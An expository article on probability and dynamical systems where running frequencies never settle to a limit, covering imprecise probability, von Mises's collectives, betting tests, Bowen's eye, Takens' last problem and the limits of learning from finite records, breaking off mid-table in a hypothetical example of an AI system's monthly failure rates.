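# Prediction and Evaluation When Frequencies Never Settle to a Limit

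## What it means for a frequency never to settle

Most statistical methods assume that the share of trials in which an event occurs approaches a fixed number as the trials accumulate. The share of heads in a long run of coin tosses approaches one half, and an insurer who follows enough drivers can treat the share who crash in a year as the probability of a crash. In some records, however, the frequency keeps rising and falling, and the swings never shrink toward zero. This can happen when the conditions behind the trials keep changing, for example when an AI system's users and underlying model change every few months. Work on such records goes back at least to a 1982 paper by Peter Walley and Terrence Fine. Most of it is in the field of imprecise probability, which describes an event by a lower and an upper probability instead of a single probability.

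The basic quantity is the running frequency: the share of all trials so far in which the event occurred, recomputed after each trial. Write $x_i = 1$ if the event occurred on trial $i$ and $x_i = 0$ if it did not. After $n$ trials the running frequency is

$$r_n = \frac{x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n}{n}.$$

The running frequency $r_n$ has a limit $r$ if, for any margin, there is a trial after which $r_n$ stays within that margin of $r$. A value is a cluster point if, for any margin, $r_n$ falls within that margin of it infinitely often, whether or not it stays there. Because $r_n$ always lies between 0 and 1, every infinite sequence of trials has at least one cluster point. If there is exactly one, it is the limit. If there are more, $r_n$ has no limit and the sequence is unsettled. The largest cluster point is the upper frequency and the smallest is the lower frequency (in the notation of analysis,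 the lim sup and lim inf of $r_n$). *Strictly Frequentist Imprecise Probability* (Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson, 2023) treats the whole set of cluster points as a probability model.

Even a frequency that never settles changes only gradually after many trials. Trial $n+1$ changes it by $(x_{n+1} - r_n)/(n+1)$, which is at most $1/(n+1)$ in size, so after a million trials no single outcome can move it by more than a millionth. As the frequency moves back and forth between its low and high values, these small steps take it arbitrarily close to everything in between. Every value between the lower and the upper frequency is therefore also a cluster point.

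By contrast, the running frequency of success in independent trials with the same chance of success converges to that chance with probability 1, by the strong law of large numbers. The frequency keeps fluctuating, but the fluctuations shrink. If the chance is 1%, the typical error is about a tenth of a percentage point after 10,000 trials and a hundredth of a point after a million.

Fröhlich and colleagues point out that the theorem assigns probability 1 to the convergent sequences under a model that already assumes independent, identical trials. Those sequences may have probability 0 under another model, so the theorem does not show that frequencies in real records settle.

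### A record that swings for ever

The simplest sequence whose frequency never settles involves no chance. It has one success, then two failures, four successes, eight failures, and so on, with each block twice as long as the last.

| Block just finished | Trials so far | Successes so far | Running frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 success | 1 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 2 failures | 3 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 4 successes | 7 | 5 | 0.714 |
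| 8 failures | 15 | 5 | 0.333 |
| 16 successes | 31 | 21 | 0.677 |
| 32 failures | 63 | 21 | 0.333 |
| 64 successes | 127 | 85 | 0.669 |
| 128 failures | 255 | 85 | 0.333 |

Each block is one trial longer than all the earlier blocks combined, so it can shift the running frequency substantially no matter how many trials came before. After every block of failures, there have been $4^m - 1$ trials for some whole number $m$. Of these, $1 + 4 + \dots + 4^{m-1} = (4^m - 1)/3$ are successes, so the running frequency is exactly 1/3. After every block of successes, it is slightly above 2/3, and the excess shrinks to zero as the blocks grow. The lower frequency is therefore 1/3 and the upper frequency 2/3.

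Anyone who knows the rule can predict every outcome of this sequence, so a sequence can be fully predictable even though its frequency has no limit. The current rate, which is the chance of success on the next trial, is always 0 or 1, so 1/3 and 2/3 do not bound it.

### How much a record must grow

Any sequence whose frequencies never settle must, for purely arithmetical reasons, contain something like the doubling blocks, contrived as they look. In *Towards a Frequentist Interpretation of Sets of Measures*, Fierens and Fine (2001) worked out how long a record must become before its frequencies can move from one value to another.

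Suppose the running frequency of an event is $p_0$ after $n_0$ trials and $p_1$ after $n_1$ trials. Let $q$ be the share of the new trials in which the event occurred. Counting occurrences gives $n_1 p_1 = n_0 p_0 + (n_1 - n_0)\,q$, and with $\beta = n_1/n_0$ for the growth of the record this becomes

$$\beta p_1 = p_0 + (\beta - 1)\,q.$$

Since $q$ cannot be negative, $\beta$ must be at least $p_0/p_1$. The same reasoning applies to the trials in which the event did not occur, so $\beta$ must also be at least $(1-p_0)/(1-p_1)$. The larger of the two ratios is the minimum for $\beta$. With more than two outcomes, the record must grow by a factor of at least the largest ratio of old frequency to new frequency over all the outcomes.

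For rare events, this constraint limits falls in the running frequency much more than rises. If a system has failed 100 times in 10,000 trials, a rate of 1%, the record needs to grow only by a factor of 0.99/0.98, or about 1.0102, to bring the rate to 2%. After 102 straight failures, the rate is almost exactly 2% (202 failures in 10,102 trials is 1.9996%). But if a system has failed 200 times in 10,000 trials, the record must double to bring the rate from 2% down to 1%, which takes another 10,000 trials without a single failure. A few more failures raise a small total by a large proportion, while past failures stay in the record and their share falls only as successful trials accumulate.

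Those are the fastest possible moves, because every new trial fails on the way up and none fails on the way down. With less extreme failure rates, the moves take longer. If the system fails in 4% of new trials, the climb from 1% to 2% takes 5,000 trials instead of 102. If it then fails in 0.5% of new trials, the return to 1% takes 20,000.

A full swing up and down multiplies the length of the record by at least the product of the two factors. For a swing between 1% and 2% the product is 2.02, so a record of 10,000 trials will exceed 11 million after ten full swings. For a swing between 1/3 and 2/3 it is 4. The doubling blocks grow at this pace, and no sequence can swing between those two frequencies appreciably faster. This is the reason for the general result in Fierens and Fine that the waiting times between successive values must grow at least exponentially. If swings of a fixed size came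 at regular intervals, each would make up a smaller share of the record than the last, and the running frequency would flatten out.

The idea of a frequency that never settles is useful only for records within a certain range of lengths. A short record cannot contain several large swings in frequency. Over a very long one, as Fierens and Fine note, ageing and other changes alter or destroy the source of the data. They therefore aim their models at records that are "long" but not "very long", and concede that the point where "very long" begins can be determined only from the real-world case.

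### Drift, subgroups and missing limits

People who say that a rate "is not stable" may mean any of three things, and a record can show one of them without the others.

Drift is a change in the current rate over time. Suppose a system fails in 1% of its first 10,000 trials and in 2% of all later ones. The running frequency is 1.5% at trial 20,000 and reaches 1.9% only at trial 100,000, but it does converge, to 2%. The running frequency can converge even when drift never ends. Suppose one coin has a 1/3 chance of heads and another has a 2/3 chance, and we switch between them every 1,000 tosses. The current rate keeps changing, but each block of 1,000 tosses is a smaller share of the total than the last, so the running frequency converges to 1/2.

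The running frequency has no limit when the stretches grow in proportion to the record. In *Data Models With Two Manifestations of Imprecision*, Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) take an example from Fabio Cozman and Lonnie Chrisman that uses the same two coins. Each stretch of tosses runs from one power of two up to the next, with the 1/3 coin used for the first half and the 2/3 coin for the second. By the end of a stretch, both coins have been used about equally, so the running frequency is close to 1/2. Halfway through a stretch, the first two thirds of all tosses so far average about 1/2 and the last third averages about 1/3, so the running frequency is about 4/9. With probability 1, it keeps moving between 4/9 and 1/2 forever.

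Endless drift in the current rate is thus necessary but not sufficient for this kind of divergence. Fröhlich and Williamson show that when trials are independent, the running frequency has, with probability 1, the same cluster points as the running average of the current rates. If the current rate converges, the running frequency therefore converges to the same value.

A subgroup whose rate differs from a stable total is a separate case. If the two coins are alternated toss by toss, the total settles at 1/2, while the odd tosses settle at 1/3 and the even tosses at 2/3. Finding this difference requires a selection rule, which picks out trials using only what happened before them. Here, "take every odd toss" is enough. Fröhlich and Williamson call the result hidden heterogeneity, and their practical example is a subpopulation whose probability differs from that of the population it belongs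 to. Whether the heterogeneity stays hidden depends on what the analyst records. Recording which coin was used separates the tosses into two groups with steady rates, but without that record the analyst has a current rate that changes on every toss.

The overall frequency can settle even when the frequency within a subgroup does not. If successes and failures alternate, the overall frequency settles at 1/2, but a rule that switches between selecting odd and even trials, in blocks that double in length, produces the unsettled sequence in the table above. These cases need different remedies. Counting only recent trials corrects for drift, but it does not reveal that one group of users has twice as many failures as another in the same week.

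### Why the limit carries so much weight

A missing limit would be a technical curiosity if probability did not, on one influential view, consist of limits. Richard von Mises proposed that view in 1919, in what *Roots of Randomness* describes as the first axiomatisation of probability. Von Mises, in *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, gave the description of mass phenomena and repetitive events as the only aim of the theory, with games of chance as a standard case. A single event, considered by itself, had no probability at all for von Mises. Probability belonged to a long sequence of trials, which he called a collective if it met two axioms:

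1. The running frequency of each event has a limit. This limit is the event's probability.
2. Every selection rule in a given class picks out a subsequence with the same limit.

The second axiom makes a collective random, and von Mises called it the law of the excluded gambling system. If the odd-numbered tosses had a different limit from the rest, a gambler could bet on those alone and profit in the long run against anyone who offered odds based on the overall frequency. The axiom has to be restricted to a given class of selection rules because, apart from trivial cases, no sequence can satisfy it for every rule one could write down. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009) counts von Mises's definition as the first well-known attempt to define randomness mathematically for an individual object.

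The alternating coin tosses above satisfy the first axiom but violate the second if the class contains "every odd toss". The sequence of doubling blocks violates the first axiom, so a success in that sequence has no probability under von Mises's definition.

Andrei Kolmogorov's 1933 axioms, which became the standard ones, define probability as an abstract measure, without reference to frequencies. Fröhlich and colleagues quote a late remark of his that there is no ground to believe that random phenomena in general have probabilities. Earlier, in 1963, he objected that limiting frequencies do nothing to justify applying probability theory in practice, where the number of trials is always finite. Fierens and Fine take this objection as their starting point.

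That second complaint is more serious because it counts against settled sequences as much as unsettled ones. Nobody has ever observed a limit, or the absence of one. Fröhlich and colleagues reasonably reply that both are idealisations of a long record. Which is the better model depends on whether the frequency in that record has steadied.

### Testing a hypothesis by betting against it

Von Mises's gambler also leads to a way of testing hypotheses that needs no limit and no sample size fixed in advance. The idea comes from Jean Ville's 1939 work, and Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) give the modern account in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*. In a betting test, a bettor starts with a capital of 1. Before each trial, the bettor stakes some of the current capital on the outcome, at odds that are fair if the hypothesis is true, and adds any winnings to the capital.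 A large capital is evidence against the hypothesis, since nobody can expect to profit at fair odds.

Suppose a hypothesis says that a system has a 1% chance of failing on every trial, and a bettor suspects the chance is 2%. The bettor's best bet multiplies the capital by 0.02/0.01 = 2 after each failure and by 0.98/0.99, just under 0.99, after each success. If the hypothesis is true, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1, so the bet is fair. If the chance is really 2%, the capital tends to grow by about 0.4% per trial and takes between 800 and 900 trials on average to reach 20 times its starting value.

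The target is 20 because, if the hypothesis is true, the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. If the bettor stops on reaching 20, the expected capital cannot exceed its starting value of 1, because every bet was fair. But if the chance of reaching 20 were greater than 1/20, the expected capital would be greater than 20 × 1/20 = 1. The same argument gives a bound of $1/a$ for any target $a$ of at least 1. Ville called this the theorem of gamblers' ruin, and today it is called Ville's inequality.

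*Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026), which applies the method to neural data, gives the rule for the customary 5% level: reject the hypothesis once the bettor's wealth exceeds 20, however many rounds there have been. The test's error guarantee is anytime-valid, meaning that it holds however often, and whenever, one looks at the data. A conventional 5% test keeps its error rate only if the sample size is fixed beforehand, so a researcher who tests after every batch and stops at the first significant result has a much higher chance of a false alarm. This practice is common. Ramdas and colleagues cite an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking for significance. They also acknowledge that anytime-valid tests may have less power to detect a false hypothesis.

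The law of large numbers is a statement about betting. *Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability* (2025) gives a strategy that risks at most one dollar and becomes infinitely rich if the law fails. On the doubling blocks, a bettor can become rich much sooner. Suppose the hypothesis is a fair coin and the bettor stakes half the capital each time on a repeat of the last outcome. A correct guess then multiplies the capital by 1.5, and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.5. Because the blocks contain long repeats and few changes, the capital passes 20 times its starting value on trial 20.

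This refutes only the hypothesis that the coin is fair. A bettor who backs a change every time would get past 20 by trial 9 on a strict alternation of successes and failures, even though the running frequency of that sequence settles at 1/2.

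## What makes frequencies keep moving

Records like the doubling blocks can come from a body moving under fixed laws, from chance alone, or from people whose numbers or habits change during the count. Something different makes the stretches grow in proportion to the record in each case.

### Bowen's eye

A dynamical system is a rule that determines how a state changes over time, and the path from one starting state is called an orbit. The share of time an orbit has spent in some region so far corresponds to the running frequency. The best-known system in which this share never settles goes back to the mathematician Rufus Bowen. Labouriau and Rodrigues (2018) note in *On Takens' Last Problem* that Bowen apparently never published it.

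The system has two points of rest in a plane, A and B. Each is a saddle, meaning that the state approaches it along one direction and moves away along another. One path runs from A to B and another runs back, and together they outline an eye. An orbit that starts inside the eye spirals out towards this outline and passes near both saddles on every round. Motion is slow near a point of rest, and each round brings the orbit closer to the saddles, so it stays longer near each one than it did on the previous round.

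The lengths of the stays follow from the rates of motion near the saddles. Let displacements from A grow at rate $a_+$ in the outgoing direction and shrink at rate $a_-$ in the incoming one, and let $b_+$ and $b_-$ be the rates at B. An orbit that arrives at A a small distance $d$ from the outline leaves once $d\,e^{a_+t}$ has grown to some fixed size, say 1. The stay therefore lasts

$$t_A = \frac{\ln(1/d)}{a_+}.$$

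During the stay at A, the incoming displacement shrinks to $e^{-a_- t_A}$, which becomes the orbit's distance from the outline when it reaches B. The stay at B then lasts $t_B = a_- t_A/b_+$, or $\lambda t_A$ with $\lambda = a_-/b_+$. By the same reasoning, the next stay at A is $\sigma = b_-/a_+$ times as long as the stay at B. The outline attracts orbits from inside when $\lambda\sigma > 1$. The stays then grow geometrically, while the journeys between the saddles take about the same time each round and soon become a negligible share of the total.

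Since each stay at A is $\sigma$ times as long as the stay at B before it, the orbit has spent close to $\sigma/(1+\sigma)$ of its time near A whenever it leaves A. By the time it leaves B, that share has dropped to about $1/(1+\lambda)$. *Abundance of wild historic behavior* (Araujo and Pinheiro, 2018) gives these two values as the exact upper and lower limits. If $\lambda$ and $\sigma$ are both 2, the limits are 2/3 and 1/3, and the orbit reproduces the doubling blocks.

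Araujo and Pinheiro cite a result of Jordan, Naudot and Young that if the time averages of a bounded quantity don't converge, then averaging those averages won't produce convergence either, no matter how many times the averaging is repeated.

The eye is sensitive both to disturbances of the orbit and to changes in the equations. With $\lambda = \sigma = 2$ and equal rates at both saddles, the orbit's distance from the outline squares at each passage. An orbit that first arrives at a distance of 0.01 comes within $10^{-512}$ eight passages later. Any steady disturbance would stop the approach long before that, and the stays would stop lengthening. The system is also exceptional, because a small change in the equations breaks the paths between the saddles. Labouriau and Rodrigues point out that such cycles can survive small changes in systems with symmetry or with boundaries, as in models of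 competing populations, where an extinct species stays extinct.

### Takens' last problem

An orbit has "historic behaviour", a term David Ruelle introduced, if the time average of some continuous function of the state fails to converge along it. The function has to be continuous because otherwise almost any orbit would qualify. Araujo and Pinheiro show this with a construction much like the doubling blocks. They take any orbit that never repeats, cut it into blocks that grow about tenfold, and collect the points of every second block into a set. The share of time the orbit spends in that set keeps rising to at least 9/10 and falling to at most 1/10, even if the orbit converges to a single point.

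By Birkhoff's ergodic theorem, if a system leaves some probability distribution unchanged, then time averages converge from all starting points except a set to which that distribution gives probability 0. This exceptional set can still have a large area, so the theorem does not rule out historic behaviour. In Bowen's eye, every such distribution gives probability 0 to the region from which orbits spiral outward, so the theorem does not guarantee that time averages converge for those orbits.

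Floris Takens asked in 2008 whether there are persistent classes of smooth systems in which historic behaviour occurs from a set of starting points with positive Lebesgue measure (length, area or volume). Hofbauer and Keller had already found isolated examples, showing that the rule $x \mapsto 4tx(1-x)$, a textbook model of population growth, has historic behaviour from almost every starting value for uncountably many values of $t$. Takens's question is difficult because it requires persistence. A property is persistent in a class of systems if every member has it. The class can be dense in some region, meaning that every system there has a member of the class arbitrarily close to it, or open, meaning that every sufficiently small change to a member produces another member. Mathematicians call the property robust if the class is open.

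In 2017, Kiriki and Soma gave an affirmative answer for smooth invertible maps of a surface. They worked in Newhouse domains, which are open sets of maps. For each map in such a set, the curves along which points approach a certain invariant set touch the curves along which points leave it, and no small change to the map removes every such contact. They proved that every Newhouse domain has a dense subset of maps with an open patch of starting points that all have historic behaviour. The patch is called a "wandering domain" because its images never overlap one another. Their method came from a model that Colli and Vargas published in 2001, and *Homoclinic tangency of codimension 2 and historic wandering domains* (2026) credits that model with the first affirmative answer.

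Berger and Biebler later extended the surface result to infinitely differentiable and analytic maps. Barrientos obtained an answer in three or more dimensions by reducing the problem to two dimensions.

Takens' problem also concerns flows, in which time runs continuously. Labouriau and Rodrigues studied differential equations in three dimensions and began with an attracting cycle like Bowen's eye, but one that connects periodic orbits instead of points of rest. Near the cycle, time averages approach the edge of a polygon without converging. This cycle is as fragile as Bowen's, so they broke it, found tangencies among the pieces, and applied Kiriki and Soma's theorem. Their answer is also of the dense kind, because for an open interval of parameter values there are equations arbitrarily close to those of their family in which an open set of starting points has historic behaviour.

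### Pluripotency

Since 2024, researchers have studied which unsettled records can occur from a set of starting points with positive measure. They start from the horseshoe, a set of points that a map stretches and folds back onto itself. Two separate regions, labelled 0 and 1, cover the horseshoe, and an orbit's record lists the region it visits at each step. Every sequence of 0s and 1s, including the doubling blocks, is the record of some point in the horseshoe. But the horseshoe has measure zero, so a starting point picked at random would miss it.

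In *Pluripotency of wandering dynamics*, Kiriki, Nakano and Soma (2026) formalise a way around this, which they call pluripotency, after stem cells. A map is pluripotent for a horseshoe if, for any orbit in the horseshoe, an arbitrarily small change to the map produces a set of starting points with positive measure whose time averages follow those of that orbit. It is strongly pluripotent if the average distance between the new orbits and the prescribed one also tends to zero. The new orbits may leave the prescribed one repeatedly, as long as the share of time they spend away from it tends to zero.

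In *Takens' last problem and strong pluripotency*, Kiriki, Li and colleagues (2024) proved that there is an open set of surface maps, at least twice differentiable, that are all strongly pluripotent for their whole horseshoe. If the doubling blocks are the prescribed sequence, then for any map in this set, some map arbitrarily close to it has an open patch of starting points that visit the two regions in that order, apart from a vanishing share of steps. The share of time in each region therefore swings between 1/3 and 2/3 forever. The 2017 theorem did not allow the sequence to be chosen in this way, but it covered every Newhouse domain, and nobody knows whether strong pluripotency extends that far.

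In three or more dimensions, Kiriki, Nakano and Soma found an open set of maps that are strongly pluripotent for part of their horseshoe. This part contains the sequences in which, at step $n$, 0s make up at least half of roughly the last $(3n)^{2/3}$ symbols, in the limit of large $n$. The doubling blocks violate this condition because their runs of 1s eventually fill that whole stretch, but many other unsettled sequences satisfy it. For example, if doubling blocks of pure 0s alternate with doubling blocks of repeated 01, the frequency of 1s swings between 1/6 and 1/3.

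Some such restriction is unavoidable there. *A robust obstruction to full strong pluripotency for wild blender-horseshoes* (Kiriki, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that in the same family of maps, with a few extra assumptions, no map near the model is strongly pluripotent for the whole horseshoe. It also extended both the positive and negative results to flows in four or more dimensions, and left open whether ordinary pluripotency can cover the whole horseshoe. *$C^1$-robust strong pluripotency for blender-horseshoes* (Soma and Tomizawa, 2026) extended the positive result to maps that are only once differentiable. Its method does not carry over to surfaces, where the question remains open.

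These theorems prove that strong pluripotency is robust, but they don't prove the same for historic behaviour, which appears only after a further small change to the map. Kiriki, Nakano and Soma say it is unknown whether historic behaviour can be robust. Systems with unsettled averages therefore lie arbitrarily close to every system in some regions, but none of these results guarantees that such a system stays unsettled if its parameters change slightly.

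### Random spells with no average length

Chance can keep a frequency moving even when nothing about the process changes over time. Suppose a machine alternates between working and broken, and the length $L$ of every spell is an independent draw from the same distribution, with

$$P(L > t) = t^{-\alpha} \quad \text{for } t \ge 1.$$

If $\alpha$ is above 1, the spells have a finite mean length, and the share of time that the machine works converges to 1/2 with probability 1. If $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, the mean is infinite. Among $n$ spells, the expected number longer than $t$ is $n t^{-\alpha}$, which equals 1 when $t = n^{1/\alpha}$, so the longest spell is roughly that long. With $\alpha = 1/2$, the longest of 100 spells lasts about 10,000 units of time, and the longest of 10,000 spells about 100 million. On average, the whole record is only $1/(1-\alpha)$ times as long as its longest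 spell, or twice as long when $\alpha = 1/2$. New spells comparable in length to the entire previous record therefore keep occurring, even though the distribution of spells never changes.

A few spells thus make up most of the record, and the share of working time depends on whether the machine was working during them. That share remains random however long the record becomes. A limit distribution John Lamperti worked out in 1958 implies that its variance tends to $(1-\alpha)/4$ instead of zero.

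A fair coin provides an example with $\alpha = 1/2$. The frequency of heads settles at 1/2, but the share of time for which heads has been in the lead does not settle at all. The lead can change hands only when the two counts are level, and the probability that $2n$ tosses go by without this happening is about $1/\sqrt{\pi n}$. By the arcsine law, which Paul Lévy found in the 1930s, the share of time in the lead satisfies, in a long game,

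$$P(\text{share} \le x) \approx \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{x}.$$

In a long series of fair coin tosses, heads leads less than a tenth of the time with probability 20%, and more than nine tenths of the time with the same probability. The probability that heads leads between 40% and 60% of the time is only 13%. These probabilities are the same for a million tosses as for a billion.

Within one endless game, the share of time in the lead has an upper frequency of 1 and a lower frequency of 0, with probability 1. At any late moment, the chance that the share exceeds 0.99 is about 6%, so the chance that it does so infinitely often is at least 6%. Reordering finitely many tosses cannot change whether this happens, and any event unaffected by such reordering has probability 0 or 1. The probability is therefore 1. The same argument shows that the share rises above every level below 1 infinitely often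 and, by symmetry, falls below every level above 0 infinitely often.

The share of broken time keeps moving only if spells in both states have infinite mean length. If only the broken spells do, the share converges to 1. *Ergodic formalism for topological attractors and historic behavior* (Pinheiro, 2022) describes a similar effect in a smooth map of a circle, where almost every orbit keeps travelling round the whole circle but the share of its time spent near one point converges to 1.

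An infinite mean is also an idealisation. If the owner replaces any machine that has been broken for a year, and working spells are capped in a similar way, the mean is finite and the share settles in a record that covers many years. In shorter records, the share can behave as if it had no limit.

### Growing populations and responses to forecasts

When the trials are people or cases, their number can grow quickly enough to keep the frequency from settling, as the lengthening spells do in Bowen's eye. Suppose good and bad years alternate, and an insurer receives claims on 1% of policies in good years and 2% in bad years. With a constant number of policies, the running frequency of claims converges to 1.5%. If the number of policies doubles every year, each year outweighs all the earlier ones combined, and the running frequency swings between about 1.33% and 1.67%. In general, if the business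 grows by a factor $g$ each year, bad years account for a share $g/(1+g)$ of the record after a bad year and $1/(1+g)$ after a good one. Growth of 10% a year produces swings between about 1.48% and 1.52%, and swings of any size fade once the growth stops.

Fröhlich and colleagues mention in a footnote that two events can each have a limiting frequency while the frequency of both occurring together has no limit. Suppose one event occurs on every second trial. The other occurs on the same trials as the first in one block and on the opposite trials in the next, alternating in this way, with each block twice as long as the last. Each event has a limiting frequency of 1/2, but the frequency with which they occur together keeps swinging between 1/6 and 1/3.

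People can also change a frequency by reacting to it. Fröhlich and colleagues open their paper with a 1993 remark by Victor Ivanenko and Valery Labkovsky that ordinary statistical regularity breaks down when people act deliberately. Suppose a factory posts the share of all shifts so far that had an accident. Workers relax when the figure falls to 10% and become careful again when it reaches 20%. Accidents happen on 30% of relaxed shifts and 5% of careful ones. If the figure is 10% after 1,000 shifts, it reaches 20% after 2,000, returns to 10% after 6,000, and reaches 20% again after 12,000. Each cycle takes six times as long as the one before, but the frequency keeps moving between 10% and 20%.

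Whether the frequency converges depends on what the workers respond to and how. If the factory posted the accident rate for only the last 100 shifts, the workers would still alternate between care and carelessness, but at fairly regular intervals, and the running frequency would converge. It would also converge if the workers switched at a single threshold of 15%, because each new shift moves the overall rate less and less, so the rate would settle at 15%. Reactions to forecasts easily cause drift, but they prevent a limit only if they take longer and longer, as they do when people wait for a lifetime average to move between two separate values.

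### Almost none or almost all

Under fair coin tossing, the strong law of large numbers gives unsettled sequences probability zero. The proof can start from an inequality of Wassily Hoeffding's, by which the running frequency $r_n$ of heads satisfies

$$P\left(|r_n - \tfrac12| > \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

The chance that $r_n$ strays from 1/2 by more than $\varepsilon$ at toss $N$ or later is at most the sum of these bounds over all $n \ge N$, which tends to zero as $N$ grows. For a margin of five percentage points and $N = 3{,}000$, this sum is below 1 in 8,000. So the set of sequences that stray beyond a given margin infinitely often has probability zero. This holds for each of the margins 1/10, 1/100, 1/1,000 and so on, and the union of these countably many sets also has probability zero. For every sequence outside that union, $r_n$ converges to 1/2.

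Topology gives the opposite answer. Two sequences count as close if they agree on a long initial stretch. A set of sequences is open if each member has a finite beginning whose every continuation is also in the set, and dense if every finite beginning has a continuation in the set. A set is meagre, or topologically negligible, if its complement contains the intersection of a countable list of open, dense sets. By a theorem of René Baire, such an intersection is itself dense in this space, so a meagre set is never the whole space.

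For each whole number $N \geq 2$, let $H_N$ be the set of sequences whose running frequency exceeds $1 - 1/N$ at some trial after the $N$th.

1. $H_N$ is open, because the trials up to that moment are enough to establish membership.
2. $H_N$ is dense. Take any beginning of length $m$ and add $mN$ successes. The running frequency is then at least $N/(N+1)$, which is greater than $1 - 1/N$.
3. The same holds for the set $L_N$ of sequences whose running frequency falls below $1/N$ at some trial after the $N$th.

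A sequence that belongs to every $H_N$ and every $L_N$ has an upper frequency of 1 and a lower frequency of 0. In the topological sense, then, almost every sequence has a frequency that keeps moving across the whole range from 0 to 1. *Emergence via non-existence of averages* (Kiriki, Nakano and Soma, 2019) proves a stronger result: in a topologically typical sequence, the frequencies of all finite patterns together come arbitrarily close, again and again, to those of every stationary random process on the same symbols. At some moments the record so far resembles fair coin tossing, at others strict alternation, and at others an unbroken run of successes.

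The same split appears in dynamical systems. Pinheiro considers continuous maps that eventually spread every open patch of starting points over the whole space. Either such a map leaves exactly one probability distribution unchanged, or topologically typical orbits have historic behaviour. The map that deletes the first binary digit of a number between 0 and 1 is an example of the second case. The numbers whose digit frequencies never settle are topologically typical, even though their total length is zero.

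### Which sense of negligible should count

The two proofs differ in how they treat long runs. After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, raising the frequency to 90% takes 4,000 heads in a row. The topological proof requires only that this continuation exist, although its probability under fair tossing is about $10^{-1204}$.

The topological result therefore gives someone who knows that the coin is fair no reason to expect large swings. But this argument, like the strong law, assumes a model, and Fröhlich and colleagues show that different mathematical choices can reverse the results. Other topologies make the settled sequences typical. A different way of coding sequences as real numbers, equivalent to tossing coins whose biases change from toss to toss, gives the unsettled sequences probability 1. They conclude that all this implies nothing about the sequences that real measurements will produce.

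Physics sometimes gives a reason to prefer one measure. In classical mechanics, Liouville's theorem identifies a volume that the motion preserves. Fröhlich and colleagues cite Detlef Dürr's view that the physical theory should determine which sets of exceptions count as small, but reply that a statistician seldom has such a theory. They also cite the philosopher Lawrence Sklar, who argued that the topological approach might leave less room for arbitrary choices than a measure does.

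Specialists in dynamical systems use both notions, for different purposes. Takens stated his problem in terms of Lebesgue measure. If he had asked only about topologically typical starting points, common chaotic systems would have been an immediate answer. To compare whole systems, Berger (2026) combines the two notions in *Emergence in dynamical systems*. Under this mixed notion, which he names after Kolmogorov, a property is typical if, in a topologically typical family of systems, it holds for Lebesgue-almost every parameter value.

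Probability is the more useful sense for forecasting wherever there is independent evidence for a model, such as a physical theory of the coin. Without that evidence, the topological result shows only that any finite sequence, however steady its frequencies, can be continued so that they never settle.

### Evidence from physical records

Only measurement can show how common unsettled frequencies are in practice. Fröhlich and colleagues conclude that they are not rare. They rely on Igor Gorban's work from 2011 to 2018, which documents physical quantities whose averages and frequencies kept fluctuating substantially over very long observation periods.

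Slow drift could explain the same fluctuations. If a quantity rises and falls over a period about as long as the record, its running average will still be moving when the measurements stop, even if it would settle in a record a hundred times longer. The later swings would keep their size only in an unsettled sequence, and observing them can take a lot of data. Ten full swings between 1/3 and 2/3 require the record to grow about a millionfold, from one minute of measurements to two years. Smaller swings require less growth but are harder to distinguish from noise.

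The mathematician Andrei Khrennikov takes a different view of the evidence in his lectures *Introduction to foundations of probability and randomness (for students in physics)* (2014), reporting that he found no experimental data that violate the stabilisation of frequencies. The biological examples he knew of concerned hidden features of the process. He also suggests that our senses and measuring devices are suited only to phenomena that repeat in a statistically stable way. If he is right, physicists would have selected stable quantities before they began to count, so the lack of unsettled frequencies in their records is weak evidence about the rest of the world.

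## What a finite record can show about settling

No finite record can show whether a frequency settles, because any finite record can be continued so that the frequency settles or so that it doesn't. If successes and failures alternate one by one from now on, the running frequency converges to 1/2, whatever happened before. If they instead come in alternating runs, each twice as long as the last, the frequency ends up swinging between about 1/3 and about 2/3 forever. A record can show only whether a single constant rate fits the period it covers.

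### Methods that may change their answer

A method can end up right about some claims that no finite record can prove. One example is the claim that a system will never fail. A method that answers "true" until the first failure and "false" from then on gives the right answer from some trial onward, whether or not the claim is true. If the claim is true, nobody ever learns that the answer is final. Formal learning theory studies which questions can be answered in this way.

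The question of whether a frequency settles does not allow it. Suppose a method reads the record one trial at a time and answers "settles" or "does not settle" after each. An adversary who knows the method can defeat it:

1. Alternate successes and failures until the running frequency is close to 1/2 and the method answers "settles". A correct method must eventually give this answer, because the alternation could continue forever.
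2. Add successes until the running frequency reaches 2/3, then failures until it falls to 1/3.
3. Go back to step 1.

The resulting sequence never settles, yet the method outputs "settles" infinitely often. Belot's *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013) calls this kind of tactic "bait and switch" and credits the argument to a 1989 paper by Kevin Kelly and Clark Glymour.

A second adversary can produce the opposite error. It makes the running frequency swing around 1/2 by a fixed amount until the method answers "does not settle", then halves the swings, waits for the same answer, and repeats. If the method keeps giving that answer, the swings shrink to zero and the sequence settles at 1/2, yet the method has answered "does not settle" infinitely often. So no method ends up permanently at "settles" for exactly the sequences that settle, or permanently at "does not settle" for exactly those that don't.

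A fixed tolerance makes half the task possible. Suppose an alarm sounds whenever the running frequency has varied by more than one percentage point since the last alarm. The alarms eventually stop if the frequency settles, but never stop if the upper and lower frequencies differ by more than a point. Even then, the gaps between alarms grow as the record gets longer, so we should expect long stretches without an alarm in both cases.

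A frequency settles if the alarms stop for every tolerance. This means that for every tolerance there is a trial such that, at every later trial, the running frequency stays within that tolerance of its value at that trial. This definition alternates between "for every" and "there is", and *Normal numbers and subsets of N with given densities* (Ki and Linton, 1994) implies that no definition with fewer alternations picks out the same sequences. The same is true of the sequences that settle at exactly 1/2, so knowing in advance what the limit must be, if there is one, would not make the question easier.

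This result also limits methods that report a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no. Combining the alarms for all tolerances gives a score that tends to 1 exactly when the frequency settles, but no score tends to 0 exactly when the frequency does not settle.

### Twelve months of failures

It is easier to determine whether the rate was constant over a past period. In a hypothetical example, an evaluator checks 10,000 randomly sampled interactions with an AI system each month.

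| Month | Failures | Rate that month | Running frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.00% | 1.00% |
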